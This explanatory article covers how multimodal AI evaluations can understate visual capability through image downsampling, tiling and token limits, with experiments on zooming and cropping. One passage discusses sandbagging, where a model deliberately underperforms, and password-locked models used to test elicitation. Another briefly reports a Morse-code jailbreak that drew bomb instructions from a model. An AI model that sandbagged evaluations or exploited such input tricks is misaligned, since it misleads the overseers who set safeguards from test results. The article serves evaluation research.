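# Under-Elicitation of Visual Capabilities in Multimodal Model Evaluations

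## What it means for a visual score to understate a model's capability

A multimodal model is an AI model that accepts more than one kind of input, most often text and images. Developers and outside evaluators measure how well such a model handles images by asking it questions about pictures and counting the correct answers. Under-elicitation occurs when they test the model in a way that produces a lower score than it could reach with reasonable effort on their part.

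In a hypothetical test, an evaluator shows a model a photograph of a laboratory bench and asks what concentration is on the label of a small bottle near one edge. The model answers 10%, but the label reads 70%. When the evaluator crops and enlarges the area around the bottle and repeats the question, the model answers 70%. Experiments have produced closely similar cases. *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?* (Ge, Li and colleagues, 2026) opens with a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, that gets an object's colour wrong in a photograph reduced to one seventeenth of its original pixels. The model names the colour correctly after the researchers enlarge the region containing the object.

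The first answer about the bottle showed only that the model failed on that photograph, at that size, with that question. The model read the same label a moment later, so the failure did not establish that it cannot read labels. The second answer is also limited evidence, because one correct reply may be luck and the evaluator had found the bottle for the model.

A capability is something a model can do under conditions someone could realistically arrange. A score is the share of questions it answers correctly under one set of conditions. Elicitation covers the prompts, tools, settings and training an evaluator uses to bring out what a model can do. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) defines elicitation similarly and ties it to measuring the full range of capabilities "that can likely be attained". *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers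 report AI capabilities, describes a capability claim that omits the elicitation as "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

The elicitation gap puts a number on the difference between two configurations:

elicitation gap = score under setup B − score under setup A

Setup A is the standard test and setup B is the stronger one, with the same model and questions in both. For example, Ge and colleagues tested three open models on V\*, a set of 191 questions about details in photographs. The models scored between 48% and 59% when the software had cut the images to about a seventeenth of their pixels, and between 91% and 95% when the researchers added an enlarged crop of the relevant region. Every model therefore gained at least 32 percentage points. Guessing explains little of this gain, because Ge and colleagues counted a response only if the model gave the correct answer more probability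 than all the alternatives combined.

A gap of that size does not by itself show under-elicitation. The researchers used an oracle crop, which they placed knowing where the answer lay. When they asked the models to mark the relevant region themselves on the same reduced images, the marked boxes covered the centre of the target for only 19% to 62% of questions, depending on the model and the question set. A model working alone could not have achieved the whole gain. A small gap does not rule out under-elicitation, because it may only mean that setup B was no better suited to the questions than setup A.

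### From image to answer

The models in these experiments are vision-language models, which take images and text and return text. Ordinary software first resizes the image to fit a limit on its pixel count. A vision encoder, a neural network that turns pictures into numbers, then processes the image in small square patches. A projector, usually a much smaller network, converts the encoder's output into a sequence of visual tokens that the language model can take in. Each token covers a small area of the image. In Qwen2.5-VL that area is 28 by 28 pixels, so an image of 448 by 448 pixels becomes a 16 by 16 grid, or 256 tokens. The language model receives these tokens, followed by the question, and generates an answer.

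A detail can disappear at any of these steps, starting with resizing. Cutting the pixel count by a factor of 17 shrinks each side of the image by a factor of about four, so a letter 20 pixels tall becomes about five pixels tall. The pixel limit depends on the model and the evaluator's settings, and many users never see the image that the encoder received.

Even when the pixels are preserved, encoding may leave the relevant region with very few tokens. In the V\* test at the coarsest setting, Qwen2.5-VL turned a typical photograph into about 247 visual tokens, and the region containing the answer, plus a margin around it, typically took up four of them. Those four tokens have to represent the object, its colour or lettering, and whatever lies next to it.

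The language model may also fail to use what the tokens contain. Ge and colleagues cite earlier studies in which researchers recovered visual information from a model's internal states even though its answers did not reflect it. They also tested this directly by giving the language model the region's existing tokens a second time, with no new encoding. Some wrong answers became right. Such cases were a minority, but in them the tokens must already have held enough information to answer correctly.

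At the last step, reporting, a model that has extracted the right answer may still fail to earn a mark because it refuses, breaks the answer format or gives only a partial reply. Refusal is a particular concern with photographs of chemicals, weapons or laboratory equipment, which may resemble material that developers train models to avoid. If the evaluator marks a refusal as wrong, a table of results doesn't distinguish it from a failure to read a label. Under the European Commission code, developers are therefore asked to fund the search for software bugs and refusals that "might lead to artificially lowered capability estimates". Evaluation teams also get access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards under the code.

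METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, offered an early scheme for deciding which failures an evaluator should fix (METR, 2024). METR calls a failure "spurious" if it is unrelated to underlying ability and a bug fix, a little training or better tooling would remove it on nearly any task. Examples include refusals and a program that accidentally cuts off the instructions. A failure is "real" if it has no obvious fix, such as when a model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept. METR also has a category for trade-offs, where a fix that helps on one kind of task may hurt performance on another.

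Enlargement behaves more like a trade-off when used as a general remedy, even though one crop corrected the misread bottle and made that failure look spurious. Ge and colleagues found that adding the crop turned between 3 and 53 correct answers into wrong ones in each combination of model, question set and image size they tried. METR's procedure for trade-offs would let an evaluator either repair such failures during the test or develop a remedy on separate practice questions and accept the failures that remain. The scheme is based more on experience than on experiment. METR described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" and had not yet run a full evaluation using them.

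### Three questions behind one score

People read a visual score as the answer to at least three different questions: what the model perceives in a single look, what it can find out with tools, and what a determined user could get from it with time, skill and a willingness to work around obstacles. A model can do badly on the first and well on the other two, as in the small example of the bottle.

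| Test | Who finds the detail | Question the score answers |
|---|---|---|
| Single-pass evaluation: one image, no tools | The model, from one view | What does the model perceive in one look? |
| Evaluation with tools, such as a zoom tool | The model, over several views | What can the model find out with tools? |
| Oracle crop | The evaluator, who knows the location | Can the model recognise the detail once somebody has found it? |
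| Evaluation that imitates a capable misuser, with hand-made crops, repeated attempts or extra training | The user and the model together | What could a determined user get from the model? |

There are good reasons to leave tools out when the question concerns a single look. A zoom tool lets the model request an enlarged crop of a region it names, so a score with the tool depends on whether the model decides to zoom, picks the right region and reads the crop correctly. A researcher comparing two vision encoders wants to measure only the visual part of that process and has to hold the rest constant. A company whose product will send each image to the model once also needs a single-pass score. For these purposes, a low single-pass score is the correct result. It understates the model's capability when someone quotes it as an answer to one of the other questions.

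For the question about tools, the setup should resemble the way people will use the model. Signatories to the Commission's code commit to matching the "expected use context", including equivalent tool access, and to accounting for integrations that already exist for similar models. METR's guidelines call for the best available tooling and list better use of vision input among the improvements METR expects from well-resourced laboratories.

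The question about a determined user sets the highest standard. METR gives several reasons for measuring what a model could do with moderate further work rather than what it does as delivered. Somebody may steal the model or obtain it through an open release, then train it further. Even if nobody does, a widely available model has many users who try many approaches, and evaluators cannot easily predict the limit of what clever prompting and tooling will achieve. The Commission's code requires elicitation that matches the abilities of the misuse actors in the scenario under study. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review that grades developers' safety policies, applies a similar standard. It gives 75% on this criterion to a policy that ties the resources spent on elicitation to those available to the relevant attackers, and asks for more detail about what those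 resources are.

Images change this last question in a way that text does not, because an oracle crop that is unrealistic for a model searching a photograph alone may be realistic for the person who took it. Someone who wants help with a piece of equipment knows where the label is and can crop the picture or move the camera closer. For that user, a test that makes the model find the label in a wide shot measures a difficulty the model need not face.

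Published elicitation standards pay little attention to this. The code lists computing time during the test, rate limits, supporting software, tools, further training and prompt design as examples of what to adjust. A zoom tool would fall under tools, but the list does not mention image resolution or cropping. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight AI developers' reporting with this part of the code. It records measures including flexible limits on text length in cybersecurity tests and, in tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, results that credit the model if any of five attempts succeeds, which would help less if every attempt used the same illegible image.

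The code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), independent experts prepared it, and developers who sign can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its signatories include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, while xAI signed only the safety chapter.

### Why the direction of the error matters

Suppose that two models score 50% and 60% on a visual test, and that better images would raise each score by 15 points. The understatement doesn't affect a customer choosing between the models, because their ranking stays the same. If it differed between the models, the customer might buy the worse one, a minor mistake they would probably notice later when using it. But if a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that scores above 70%, it would release the better model without them, even though that model would have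 scored 75% with better images.

Safety testing often takes this second form. *Declare and Justify* (2024) describes the usual procedure: evaluators identify ways a model could cause harm, work out which lesser abilities would appear first, design tasks that stand in for those abilities, and try to get the model to do them. If the model succeeds, the developer stops until sufficient precautions are in place. If it fails, work continues. Under-elicitation happens when evaluators don't try well enough to get the model to do the tasks, so a dangerous model can fail them just as a harmless one would.

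For this reason *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) treats a developer's capability evaluation as a lower bound. Someone with better prompts, tools or training may bring out more than the developer did. A success shows that a capability exists, provided the evaluator has excluded luck and memorised answers. A failure supports a rule-out claim, that the model lacks a capability above a stated threshold, only to the extent that the attempt was good. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue et al., 2025), a statement of research priorities from an international conference, judged that current tests "are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour". In one of its examples, people discovered only after a model's release that it gave bomb-making instructions to users who asked in Morse code. There too, changing the form of the input produced a result that earlier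 tests had missed.

Overestimating a model's capability can also do harm, by delaying a useful product or bringing unnecessary restrictions, and METR's guidelines include advice on avoiding it. But a worrying score usually prompts somebody to check it again, which a reassuring score does not.

A low score may also come from sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. Under-elicitation is the evaluator's shortcoming and involves no deception by the model. The Commission's code lists the two as separate risks, and they call for different remedies. A larger crop can help a model that could not read a label, but a sandbagging model may read the label and still answer wrongly. METR adds that a developer may have adjusted a model to fail an evaluation's particular tasks while leaving most of its underlying ability intact. To test whether an elicitation procedure can uncover hidden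 skill, METR suggests trying it on a "password-locked" model, one trained to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. If the procedure cannot recover a skill that model is known to have, failing to find the skill in another model is weak evidence that the other model lacks it.

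## How images are resized and tiled before a model processes them

The software that prepares an image for the vision encoder follows different rules for different models, so the same file can reach one model with all its pixels and another with a seventh of them. The rules are mostly simple arithmetic, so an evaluator can calculate in advance how large a detail will be at the encoder.

Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL, open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, combine each two-by-two block of patches into one token. Patches in Qwen2.5-VL are 14 pixels wide, so each token covers 28 by 28 pixels. Patches in Qwen3-VL are 16 pixels wide, so each token covers 32 by 32 pixels. *VTCBench* (2025), a test of how well models read long texts from images, reports that an 896-by-896-pixel image becomes 1,024 tokens in Qwen2.5-VL and 784 in Qwen3-VL.

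### Three designs

Both Qwen models use dynamic resolution, meaning that a larger image produces more tokens. The original Qwen-VL resized every image to one fixed size. According to *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026), Qwen2-VL dropped that rule, and the token count has since followed the image size in small steps. This requires an encoder that can handle images of any shape. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes further training on images of varying sizes and adjustments to the position encoding, the numbers that record each patch's position in the image.

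This design preserves nearly all the detail in a picture until the picture exceeds the visual-token budget, which whoever runs the model can change. *R³Sieve* (2026), a study of questions about high-resolution images, allowed Qwen3-VL 16,384 tokens, enough for a picture of almost 17 megapixels. But long token sequences take more memory and computing time, so many evaluators have a reason to set the budget lower. Ge and colleagues found that the two Qwen models scored between 79% and 84% on V\* at native resolution, but at most 59% at the coarsest setting. Changing this setting alone, without cropping or tools, therefore changed scores by at least 20 percentage points.

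The software for InternVL3, another open model, cuts the picture into square tiles of 448 by 448 pixels, and the encoder processes each tile separately. Each tile yields 256 tokens after the fourfold token reduction that *VLMs Can Aggregate Scattered Training Patches* (2025) describes. The model also receives a thumbnail, the whole picture shrunk to the size of one tile. Ge and colleagues used at most 12 tiles. *R³Sieve* allowed the later InternVL3.5 up to 36, which with the thumbnail gives (36 + 1) × 256 = 9,472 tokens.

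Tiling keeps more detail than a single small image would, but a border between tiles can run through a word. The encoder then processes the two fragments separately, and the language model has to combine them from their tokens. The thumbnail contains the whole word, but at a much smaller size. A label 12 pixels high on a screen 2,160 pixels high would be about 2.5 pixels high in the thumbnail.

A grid of square tiles also rarely matches the shape of the picture. For a widescreen (16:9) image, the closest match among grids of up to 12 tiles is twice as wide as it is high, so software that stretches the image to fill that grid makes every letter 12.5% too wide. A larger tile limit reduces the distortion because it allows more grid shapes. Amazon's Nova models don't use this kind of grid, but according to AWS, Amazon's cloud division, they similarly rescale each image to the closest of a preset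 list of aspect ratios.

Anthropic's Claude models use one global resize under a cap. Anthropic's *Vision*, the company's guide to sending images to Claude, defines a visual token as a block of 28 by 28 pixels, which gives this rule, with the brackets meaning "round up":

visual tokens = ⌈width / 28⌉ × ⌈height / 28⌉

Each model has a maximum length for an image's longer edge and a maximum number of tokens per image. Claude 4.7 and later models accept up to 2,576 pixels and 4,784 tokens, and all others accept up to 1,568 pixels and 1,568 tokens. The software finds the largest size that satisfies both limits and keeps the image's proportions.

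Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* points out that the token limit determines the size of nearly all photographs and screenshots. An A4 page scanned at 1075×1520 pixels is within the lower limit on edge length, but it needs 39 × 55 = 2,145 tokens, so the software reduces it to 924×1307. The software then pads the right and bottom edges until the width and height are multiples of 28 pixels, which discards none of the image.

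A global resize does not split words or distort shapes, but it loses fine detail evenly across the image. A blank wall in a photograph keeps the same fraction of its pixels as the label in front of it, so giving the label more tokens requires cropping the image.

### One screenshot, step by step

Consider a screenshot of 3840×2160 pixels, the size of a 4K display, containing a label whose letters are 12 pixels high. A Claude model with the lower limits receives it at 1456×819 pixels, or 1,560 tokens. Each side has shrunk by a factor of 2.64, so the letters are now about 4.5 pixels high. The downsampling factor, the original pixel count divided by the pixel count the model receives, is

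(3840 × 2160) / (1456 × 819) ≈ 7.0

A model with the higher limits receives 2576×1449 pixels, or 4,784 tokens. The letters are then about 8 pixels high and the downsampling factor is 2.2.

Now suppose the evaluator crops a region of 400×225 pixels around the label. In the full screenshot this region occupied the equivalent of about 17 tokens under the lower limits and 52 under the higher ones. Sent unaltered, the crop produces 15 × 9 = 135 tokens and the letters regain their original 12 pixels. Claude's software does not enlarge small images, so any further gain depends on the evaluator. Enlarging the crop to 2576×1449 before sending it brings the letters to

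12 × (2576 / 400) ≈ 77 pixels

and gives the region all 4,784 tokens.

Enlarging the crop can help even though it only interpolates between the region's 90,000 original pixels. The crop has to come from the original file, because the same region in the 1456×819 version measures only about 152×85 pixels, and enlarging it can't restore strokes that the first resize blurred together.

### The settings at OpenAI and Google

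OpenAI's application programming interface (API) offers up to four levels of image detail: low, high, original and auto. If an evaluator doesn't specify a level, the API uses auto, which works differently depending on the model. For GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5, auto is the same as original. For GPT-5.4, it is the same as high, which limits the longer side to 2,048 pixels and the image to 2,500 patches of 32 by 32 pixels. GPT-5.2 does not support original.

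The published rules give these results for the 4K screenshot:

| Model and setting | Size the model receives | Height of the 12-pixel label | Downsampling factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, lower limits | 1456×819 | 4.5 pixels | 7.0 |
| Claude, higher limits | 2576×1449 | 8 pixels | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o or GPT-4.1, default | 1365×768 | 4.3 pixels | 7.9 |
| GPT-5.4, default | 2048×1152 | 6.4 pixels | 3.5 |
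| GPT-5.4, original | 3840×2160 | 12 pixels | 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra, default | 3840×2160 | 12 pixels | 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low | 512×288 | 1.6 pixels | 56 |

For GPT-5.4, switching from the default setting to "original" nearly doubles the label's height. OpenAI's *Getting the Most out of GPT-5.4 for Vision and Document Understanding* recommends this change for handwriting, small labels and dense tables, where it "can significantly improve results". Anyone who ran GPT-5.4 on such material at the default setting used a weaker configuration than OpenAI recommends.

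The level names can also mislead. On GPT-5.4, low has the same 2,048-pixel limit as high and a larger patch budget, so both levels turn this screenshot into the same 2048×1152 image. An evaluator who compared them would find no elicitation gap and might conclude that resolution doesn't matter for the task, even though the comparison didn't vary it.

Google sets a token allowance for each image rather than a pixel size. According to Google's *Media resolution*, an image sent to a Gemini 4 or Gemini 3 model gets about 280 tokens at low, 560 at medium, 1,120 at high and 2,240 at ultra high. The default is the same as high, so only ultra high allows more tokens. *A Table Is Worth 64 Tokens* (2026), a study of questions about tables in documents, notes that the allowance does not depend on the image's dimensions. If 1,120 tokens were spread evenly over the 4K screenshot, each would cover about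 86 by 86 original pixels.

The number of tokens an image gets also depends on the format in which the evaluator submits it. By default, Gemini allots 1,120 tokens to a page sent as an image, 560 to the same page in a PDF, and 70 to a video frame. Google advises that quality for ordinary documents usually stops improving at 560 tokens, so the PDF default may be harmless for a typed letter, but this advice does not cover a photograph of an instrument panel submitted as a PDF.

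Defaults also change between model generations. An earlier version of Google's *Media resolution* gives the Gemini 2.5 default as 256 tokens plus a Pan & Scan feature. If an evaluator tests two generations with the resolution setting left blank, the difference in scores reflects both improvements in the model and changes in image preparation.

### How a score can fall without anyone noticing

By default, Anthropic's API shrinks an oversized image without returning an error, and the model answers as usual. An evaluator then can't tell from a wrong answer alone whether the model misread a clear label or received an illegible one. An optional setting makes the API return an error instead of resizing, so evaluators can at least find out which questions are affected.

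Exceeding a file-size limit does produce an error, but fixing it may lower the model's score. Anthropic accepts images of up to 10 megabytes through its own API, while Amazon's Bedrock service accepts up to 5 megabytes. Programmers often compress an image until the service accepts it. JPEG, the usual format for this, saves space by discarding fine variation, and Anthropic warns that heavy or repeated compression can make text difficult to read. Compression leaves the width, height and token count unchanged, so the damage would not show up in a log of image dimensions. Anthropic advises inspecting the actual images sent to the API, which catches every problem introduced before the provider's own resize.

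Evaluators also shrink images themselves, sometimes following advice that was once good but is now out of date. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) recommended starting with 1280×720 screenshots for Claude 4.6 models. The guide warned that a 16-pixel checkbox on a 4K screen becomes about 5 pixels high at that size, and it recommended 1920×1080 for Claude Opus 4.7. A test program that still used 1280×720 would send later models about a quarter of the pixels they could have used.

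Resizing can lower a model's score even when the model has perceived everything correctly. Suppose a model has to click a button 1,800 pixels from the left edge of a 1920×1080 screenshot, and the API has reduced the screenshot to 1456×819. The model correctly places the button at 1,365 pixels in the image it received. If the test program applies that number to the original screen, it clicks 435 pixels too far left and records a failure. In its guide, Anthropic named this mismatch as the main cause of inaccurate clicks at high resolutions. For screenshots returned through its computer-use and browser tools, Anthropic now rejects oversized images instead of shrinking them, which makes the problem visible.

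Enlarging images can raise or lower a model's score, depending on the task. *GOTS* (2026), a study of ways to reduce visual tokens, tested Qwen2-VL-7B under two settings. One let each image produce between 256 and 2,048 tokens according to its size, and the other resized every image to produce 2,048 tokens. Forcing the larger size lowered the score on OCRBench, a test of reading text in images, from 85.3% to 81.7%, but raised the score on TextVQA, which asks questions about text in photographs, from about 82% to 83%. An evaluator looking for the strongest setup has to try the settings on practice questions for the task.

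### What changing the size does to answers

Most benchmarks show each image at one size, so they cannot measure how many answers depend on that size. Schild and de Melo (2026) varied the size in *Can't Find Waldo*. They asked ten open models with up to 12 billion parameters the same 1,000 questions, 200 from each of five benchmarks covering charts, geometry, and general questions about pictures. They then repeated the questions with altered images that contained the same information.

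One alteration enlarged the whole image by factors of 1.5 to 6, filling in the new pixels by interpolation. The other placed the unaltered image on a larger white canvas, which changes the number of tokens and the position of the patch borders. Some canvases were extended in both directions and others in only one, which made the latter unusually long. Human reviewers checked a sample of the altered images and judged that the vast majority still supported the same answer. A small language model graded the free-form answers, and its grades matched those of human graders in more than 97% of 500 checked cases.

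Schild and de Melo reported two measures. The Area Under the Scaling Curve (AUSC) uses only the questions a model answered correctly on the original image. It averages the model's accuracy on them over a series of M alterations T:

AUSC = 1/(M − 1) × Σ ½ [Acc(Tⱼ) + Acc(Tⱼ₊₁)], summed over j = 1 to M − 1

A value of 1 means the model kept every correct answer. The Prediction Variance Score (PVS) is the share of the model's wrong answers that became right after an alteration.

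Between 29% and 49% of the original errors became correct answers, depending on the model and the alteration. Models also lost many answers they had previously got right, with AUSC ranging from 0.51 to 0.89. Pixtral-12B had both the highest and lowest scores. It kept most of its correct answers when the image was enlarged but only about half when the canvas was extended in one direction. Qwen3-VL-8B was less stable under enlargement (0.68) than under padding (0.83 to 0.87).

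The shape of the image may partly explain the loss of accuracy. Padding in one direction lowered accuracy by 5% to 18%, while padding in both lowered it by at most 10%, despite adding more tokens. Schild and de Melo infer that extreme proportions disrupt the models' position encoding, and that this matters more than the distraction of extra blank tokens. White space was not harmful in itself, since covering everything irrelevant in a set of high-resolution photographs with white improved the performance of all the models they tested.

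A model's score at a single image size can miss many questions that it answers correctly when the image is altered. Llama-3.2-11B answered about half of the questions correctly on the original images. It got another 38.7% wrong at first but right under at least one alteration, and the remaining 11.4% wrong every time. Schild and de Melo conclude from such results that "only a small fraction of incorrect predictions stem from fundamental reasoning limitations".

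That conclusion goes further than the data allow. A model that gets many attempts at a multiple-choice question will sometimes be right by luck. One of the five benchmarks, MME, consists of yes-or-no questions, so changing a wrong answer automatically makes it correct. The size of the effect also depends on the measure used. Llama's PVS is 47.7%, but a related measure of errors turning into correct answers, adjusted for the number of original errors, is 16.6%. The results also don't fit the simple explanation that large images lose detail, because in seven of the ten models, errors on small images were more likely to change than errors on large ones.

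The experiment shows that many wrong answers from these small models are unstable, but not that an evaluator could recover 38.7 points for Llama. The evaluator would need to know the answer to pick the successful version of each image, much as an oracle crop requires knowing the location. Applying a single rule to every image would also make some correct answers wrong.

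## Why enlarging a region can correct a wrong answer

Schild and de Melo showed that wrong answers often change with image size, but their experiment could not show why. Zooming in on a region also changes several things at once, so it is hard to tell which one corrected the answer. It may restore pixels that resizing removed. It also gives the region more visual tokens, removes the rest of the picture, and presents the evidence to the language model a second time.

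Researchers have argued for each of these causes, and each implies a different repair. If pixels were missing, the evaluator has to go back to the original file. If the detail survived but had too few tokens, spreading the same pixels over more tokens should be enough. If the background interfered, masking it should work without enlargement. If the model encoded the evidence but did not use it, giving the language model the same tokens again might help.

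| Explanation | What should correct the answer | What should add nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Missing pixels | A crop from the original file | Enlarging the pixels the model already received |
| Too few tokens | Enlarging the region, even without new detail | Cropping the region without enlarging it |
| Background interference | Masking or cropping away the surroundings | Enlarging the whole picture |
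| Unused evidence | Repeating the region's existing tokens | Encoding the region again |

A higher average score after zooming fits all four explanations. Telling them apart requires an experiment that supplies one ingredient at a time.

### Changing one thing at a time

Ge and colleagues ran such an experiment on versions of Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3 with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Besides V\*, they used 844 ZoomBench questions about details and 1,000 questions from TextVQA. They varied the downsampling factor from about 17 down to 1 by changing the pixel limit. InternVL3's tiling kept its factor at 2.8 or more, and they did not run that model on TextVQA.

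They studied only failures that a zoom corrected. The model had to answer wrongly at first and correctly after receiving an oracle crop from the original file, while a sham crop of the same size from a random region had to leave the answer wrong. This gave 2,753 failures. For each one they kept the first view of the image unchanged and varied the second look. For a typical V\* question at a factor of 17, Qwen2.5-VL had received the relevant region as 56 by 56 pixels, or four tokens, and the second looks were:

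- the same four tokens again, with no new encoding;
- the region on its own, either cropped at 56 by 56 pixels or left in place with everything else masked;
- the same 56 by 56 pixels stretched to 448 by 448, which makes 256 tokens but adds no detail;
- the region cut from the original file and shown at 448 by 448 pixels.

Any change to the prompt can flip an answer by chance, so the researchers gave each second look its own sham. In the masking sham, they hid everything except a random region, and 9% to 15% of the V\* and ZoomBench failures flipped to correct answers, even though the target was usually hidden.

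Three photographs illustrate the differences. In the paper's opening example, Qwen2.5-VL got the colour of a purple bag wrong. A person can see the purple in the small crop, but the model named it only after the researchers enlarged it using the same pixels. For a question about a dog, isolating the region without enlarging it was enough to correct the answer. In the third photograph, the model mistook a spider on a sail for a bird until it received the original pixels.

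### Most of these failures did not need new pixels

At a downsampling factor of 17, enlarging pixels already given to the model corrected 47% to 73% of the failures, depending on the model and question set. Enlarging a random region corrected 1% to 3%. Missing pixels don't fully explain the failures, because if they did, the two figures would have been about equal.

On V\* and ZoomBench, showing the model a crop of the pixels it had received, without enlarging it, corrected 20% to 27% of the failures on images reduced at least twofold. Enlarging the same crop corrected 65% to 74%. Both versions remove the surroundings and contain the same information, so the difference comes from spreading the target over more tokens.

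Reusing the existing tokens corrected only 4% to 19% of the failures at a factor of 17. This only weakly supports the unused-evidence explanation, but Ge and colleagues tested just the simplest kind of reuse and acknowledge that more elaborate methods may correct more failures.

Many failures yielded to several remedies, so the researchers assigned each one to the cheapest remedy that worked while its sham did not. They ranked reuse as cheapest, followed by isolation, enlargement and new pixels. The averages over the models are:

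| Question set and downsampling factor | Reuse tokens | Isolate region | Enlarge received pixels | New pixels required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V\*, 17 | 13% | 22% | 42% | 23% |
| V\*, 4 | 24% | 29% | 35% | 12% |
| ZoomBench, 17 | 12% | 15% | 32% | 41% |
| ZoomBench, 4 | 23% | 25% | 29% | 23% |
| TextVQA, 17–18 | 5% | 10% | 36% | 50% |
| TextVQA, 4 | 17% | 20% | 41% | 23% |

Some rows do not add up to 100% because of rounding.

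Missing pixels matter most when the first image is heavily reduced. New pixels were necessary for 23% to 50% of the failures at a reduction factor of 17 and for 12% to 23% at a factor of 4. After controlling for target size, each doubling of the reduction factor multiplied the odds of needing new pixels by 1.5 to 1.6. On the two object sets, target size did not affect these odds, but smaller targets needed enlargement more often.

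A different mix of questions does not explain the shift. In 304 cases, a zoom corrected the same model's answer to the same question at both factors. New pixels were necessary in 45% of these cases at a factor of 17 and in 16% at a factor of 4. The experiment still cannot fully separate the effect of pixels from the effect of tokens in the first view, because a smaller image has fewer of both.

The 50% figure for text is probably too high. At the coarsest setting, the researchers capped each text crop at 64 tokens, which enlarged the typical region only about threefold per side, compared with seven- or eightfold on V\*. When they lifted the cap, 27% to 35% of the text failures still could not be corrected from the pixels the model had received, versus 6% to 17% on V\*.

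Results at native resolution are the clearest evidence that missing pixels don't fully explain why zooming helps. At native resolution, the model already receives every pixel of the photograph, so a crop cannot add any. Yet zooming raised the V\* score from 79% to 94% for Qwen2.5-VL and from 84% to 95% for Qwen3-VL. An evaluator who sends full-size images and sees no resizing in the logs may therefore understate what the model can recognise.

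### How much enlargement helps

Enlarging an object's received pixels gave 90% of the eventual benefit only when the region reached 6 to 12 times its first-pass width and height, or 36 to 144 times its original number of tokens. A region that started with four tokens would need 144 to 576.

Enlarging crops from the original file beyond their native size also corrected more wrong answers. When the first pass had shrunk the image to one-seventeenth of its area, a crop at native size was about four times as large per side as the same region in the first pass. Doubling that to eight times adds no information, but the share of object failures that were corrected rose by a further 8 to 27 percentage points.

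For text, enlarging the received pixels stopped helping at about four times per side, and between 8 and 32 times, the share of corrected failures fell by 16 to 18 percentage points. An evaluator who enlarges every crop as far as the token budget allows would lose part of the gain on labels and signs.

At a factor of 17, 68% to 94% of failures were recoverable without new pixels, counting a failure as recoverable if a simpler remedy or any level of enlargement corrected it. This count is generous because it allows up to 11 sizes per question and credits the best one, whereas a test program would have to choose the size without knowing which one works. Enlarging random regions, with the same number of tries, corrected 2% to 14% of failures.

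### Where other findings agree and conflict

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *HiDe*, concluded that background interference, rather than object size, is the main reason models fail on high-resolution images. They enlarged whole V\* images by various factors for Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 and found no stable gain in accuracy, which sometimes fell on questions about several objects. When they kept the resolution fixed and masked the background in 100 steps, Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy rose as the mask grew. Trimming the blank area left by the mask raised accuracy further, while adding blank area lowered it.

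The failure of whole-image enlargement can be consistent with the token explanation, because enlarging everything increases the target's and background's tokens in the same proportion. In the typical V\* case above, the target region has four of 247 tokens, or 1.6%, and it would keep that share at any size. Adding a 256-token crop raises its share to about 52%. The crop could therefore help where whole-image enlargement fails if the model needs more tokens on the target and also loses accuracy when irrelevant tokens multiply.

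The amount of downsampling explains some of the remaining disagreement. Ge and colleagues place the masking result near native resolution, where isolation and reuse also corrected most V\* failures in their own data. When images were downsampled by a factor of 17, masking or cropping without enlargement corrected only 29% to 41% of those failures. Background interference therefore explains errors well when images are close to native resolution, but poorly when they are severely downsampled. Masking everything except the target also shows the model where to look. Neither experiment removes this hint, so it may account for part of the gain.

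Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Perceptual Limitation of Multimodal Large Language Models*, had already found evidence for three of the explanations under simpler conditions. They asked five open models to read numbers printed on a white background. To test whether missing pixels caused errors, they blurred the digits by shrinking them and then enlarging them back to their original size. Accuracy rose with the font size at which the digits had been drawn, then levelled off at about size 8, roughly the point where people could read them. Below that size, the blurred images no longer contained enough information to identify the digits.

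They then held the detail at the threshold and enlarged the digits by up to 5.5 times. Most of the models improved. The exceptions were LLaVA-1.5, which changed little, and Qwen-VL-Chat, which had trained on a large collection of text images and read the small digits well from the start. The need for more tokens thus depends partly on training. Adding up to nine other numbers to the page made all five models less accurate, which supports the background explanation. With the extra numbers, Qwen-VL-Chat still read perfectly at font size 12 but lost about 10 points at size 8, so the added numbers reduced accuracy more when the target was small.

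In one counterintuitive result, four of the five models were more accurate when a vertical border between two patches ran through a number than when the number was inside a single patch. The number's pixels and size were the same in both cases, but the divided number contributed to more tokens. Horizontal borders, which cut through every digit, usually did not raise accuracy.

*MLLMs Know Where to Look* (2025) reports the same dependence on size in real photographs. TextVQA accuracy falls as the answer text gets smaller, and human-placed crops improve accuracy most on small and medium text.

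Li, Sleem and colleagues (2026), in *The Last Visible Pixel*, built FineSightBench to find the smallest letters, shapes and objects that models can perceive, with separate tasks for perception and reasoning. Ge and colleagues cite it to support the view that the first look did not preserve the detail, but its results fit a shortage of tokens at least as well as a loss during resizing. The images measure 448 by 448 pixels, and Vohra and Xu (2026) point out in *Know When to Zoom* that no service shrinks an image of that size. A model that misses a pattern has therefore received all its pixels, so the cause must lie in the encoder or later.

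Two earlier projects anticipated the enlargement result. Ge and colleagues report that the 2024 paper on Dragonfly, a vision-language model, compared training on crops from the original image with training on crops from a version only 336 pixels wide, and that the low-resolution crops delivered most of the benefit. S², also from 2024, fed enlarged copies of an image to existing encoders and obtained better results, even though interpolation had added no information. Both findings agree with Ge and colleagues' results at moderate downsampling, but they provide little evidence about heavily reduced images.

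There is some similar evidence for frontier models. *Do vision-language models search like humans?* (2026) tested whether GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 could find a target among 16 or 32 small letters. Both models found it every time, even after shrinking and re-enlarging the image had blurred the letters to smears a few pixels wide. Losing fine detail did little harm while the letters kept their size. However, telling a T from an L is easy, and reading a serial number through the same blur would be much harder.

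### Limits of the evidence, and commercial models

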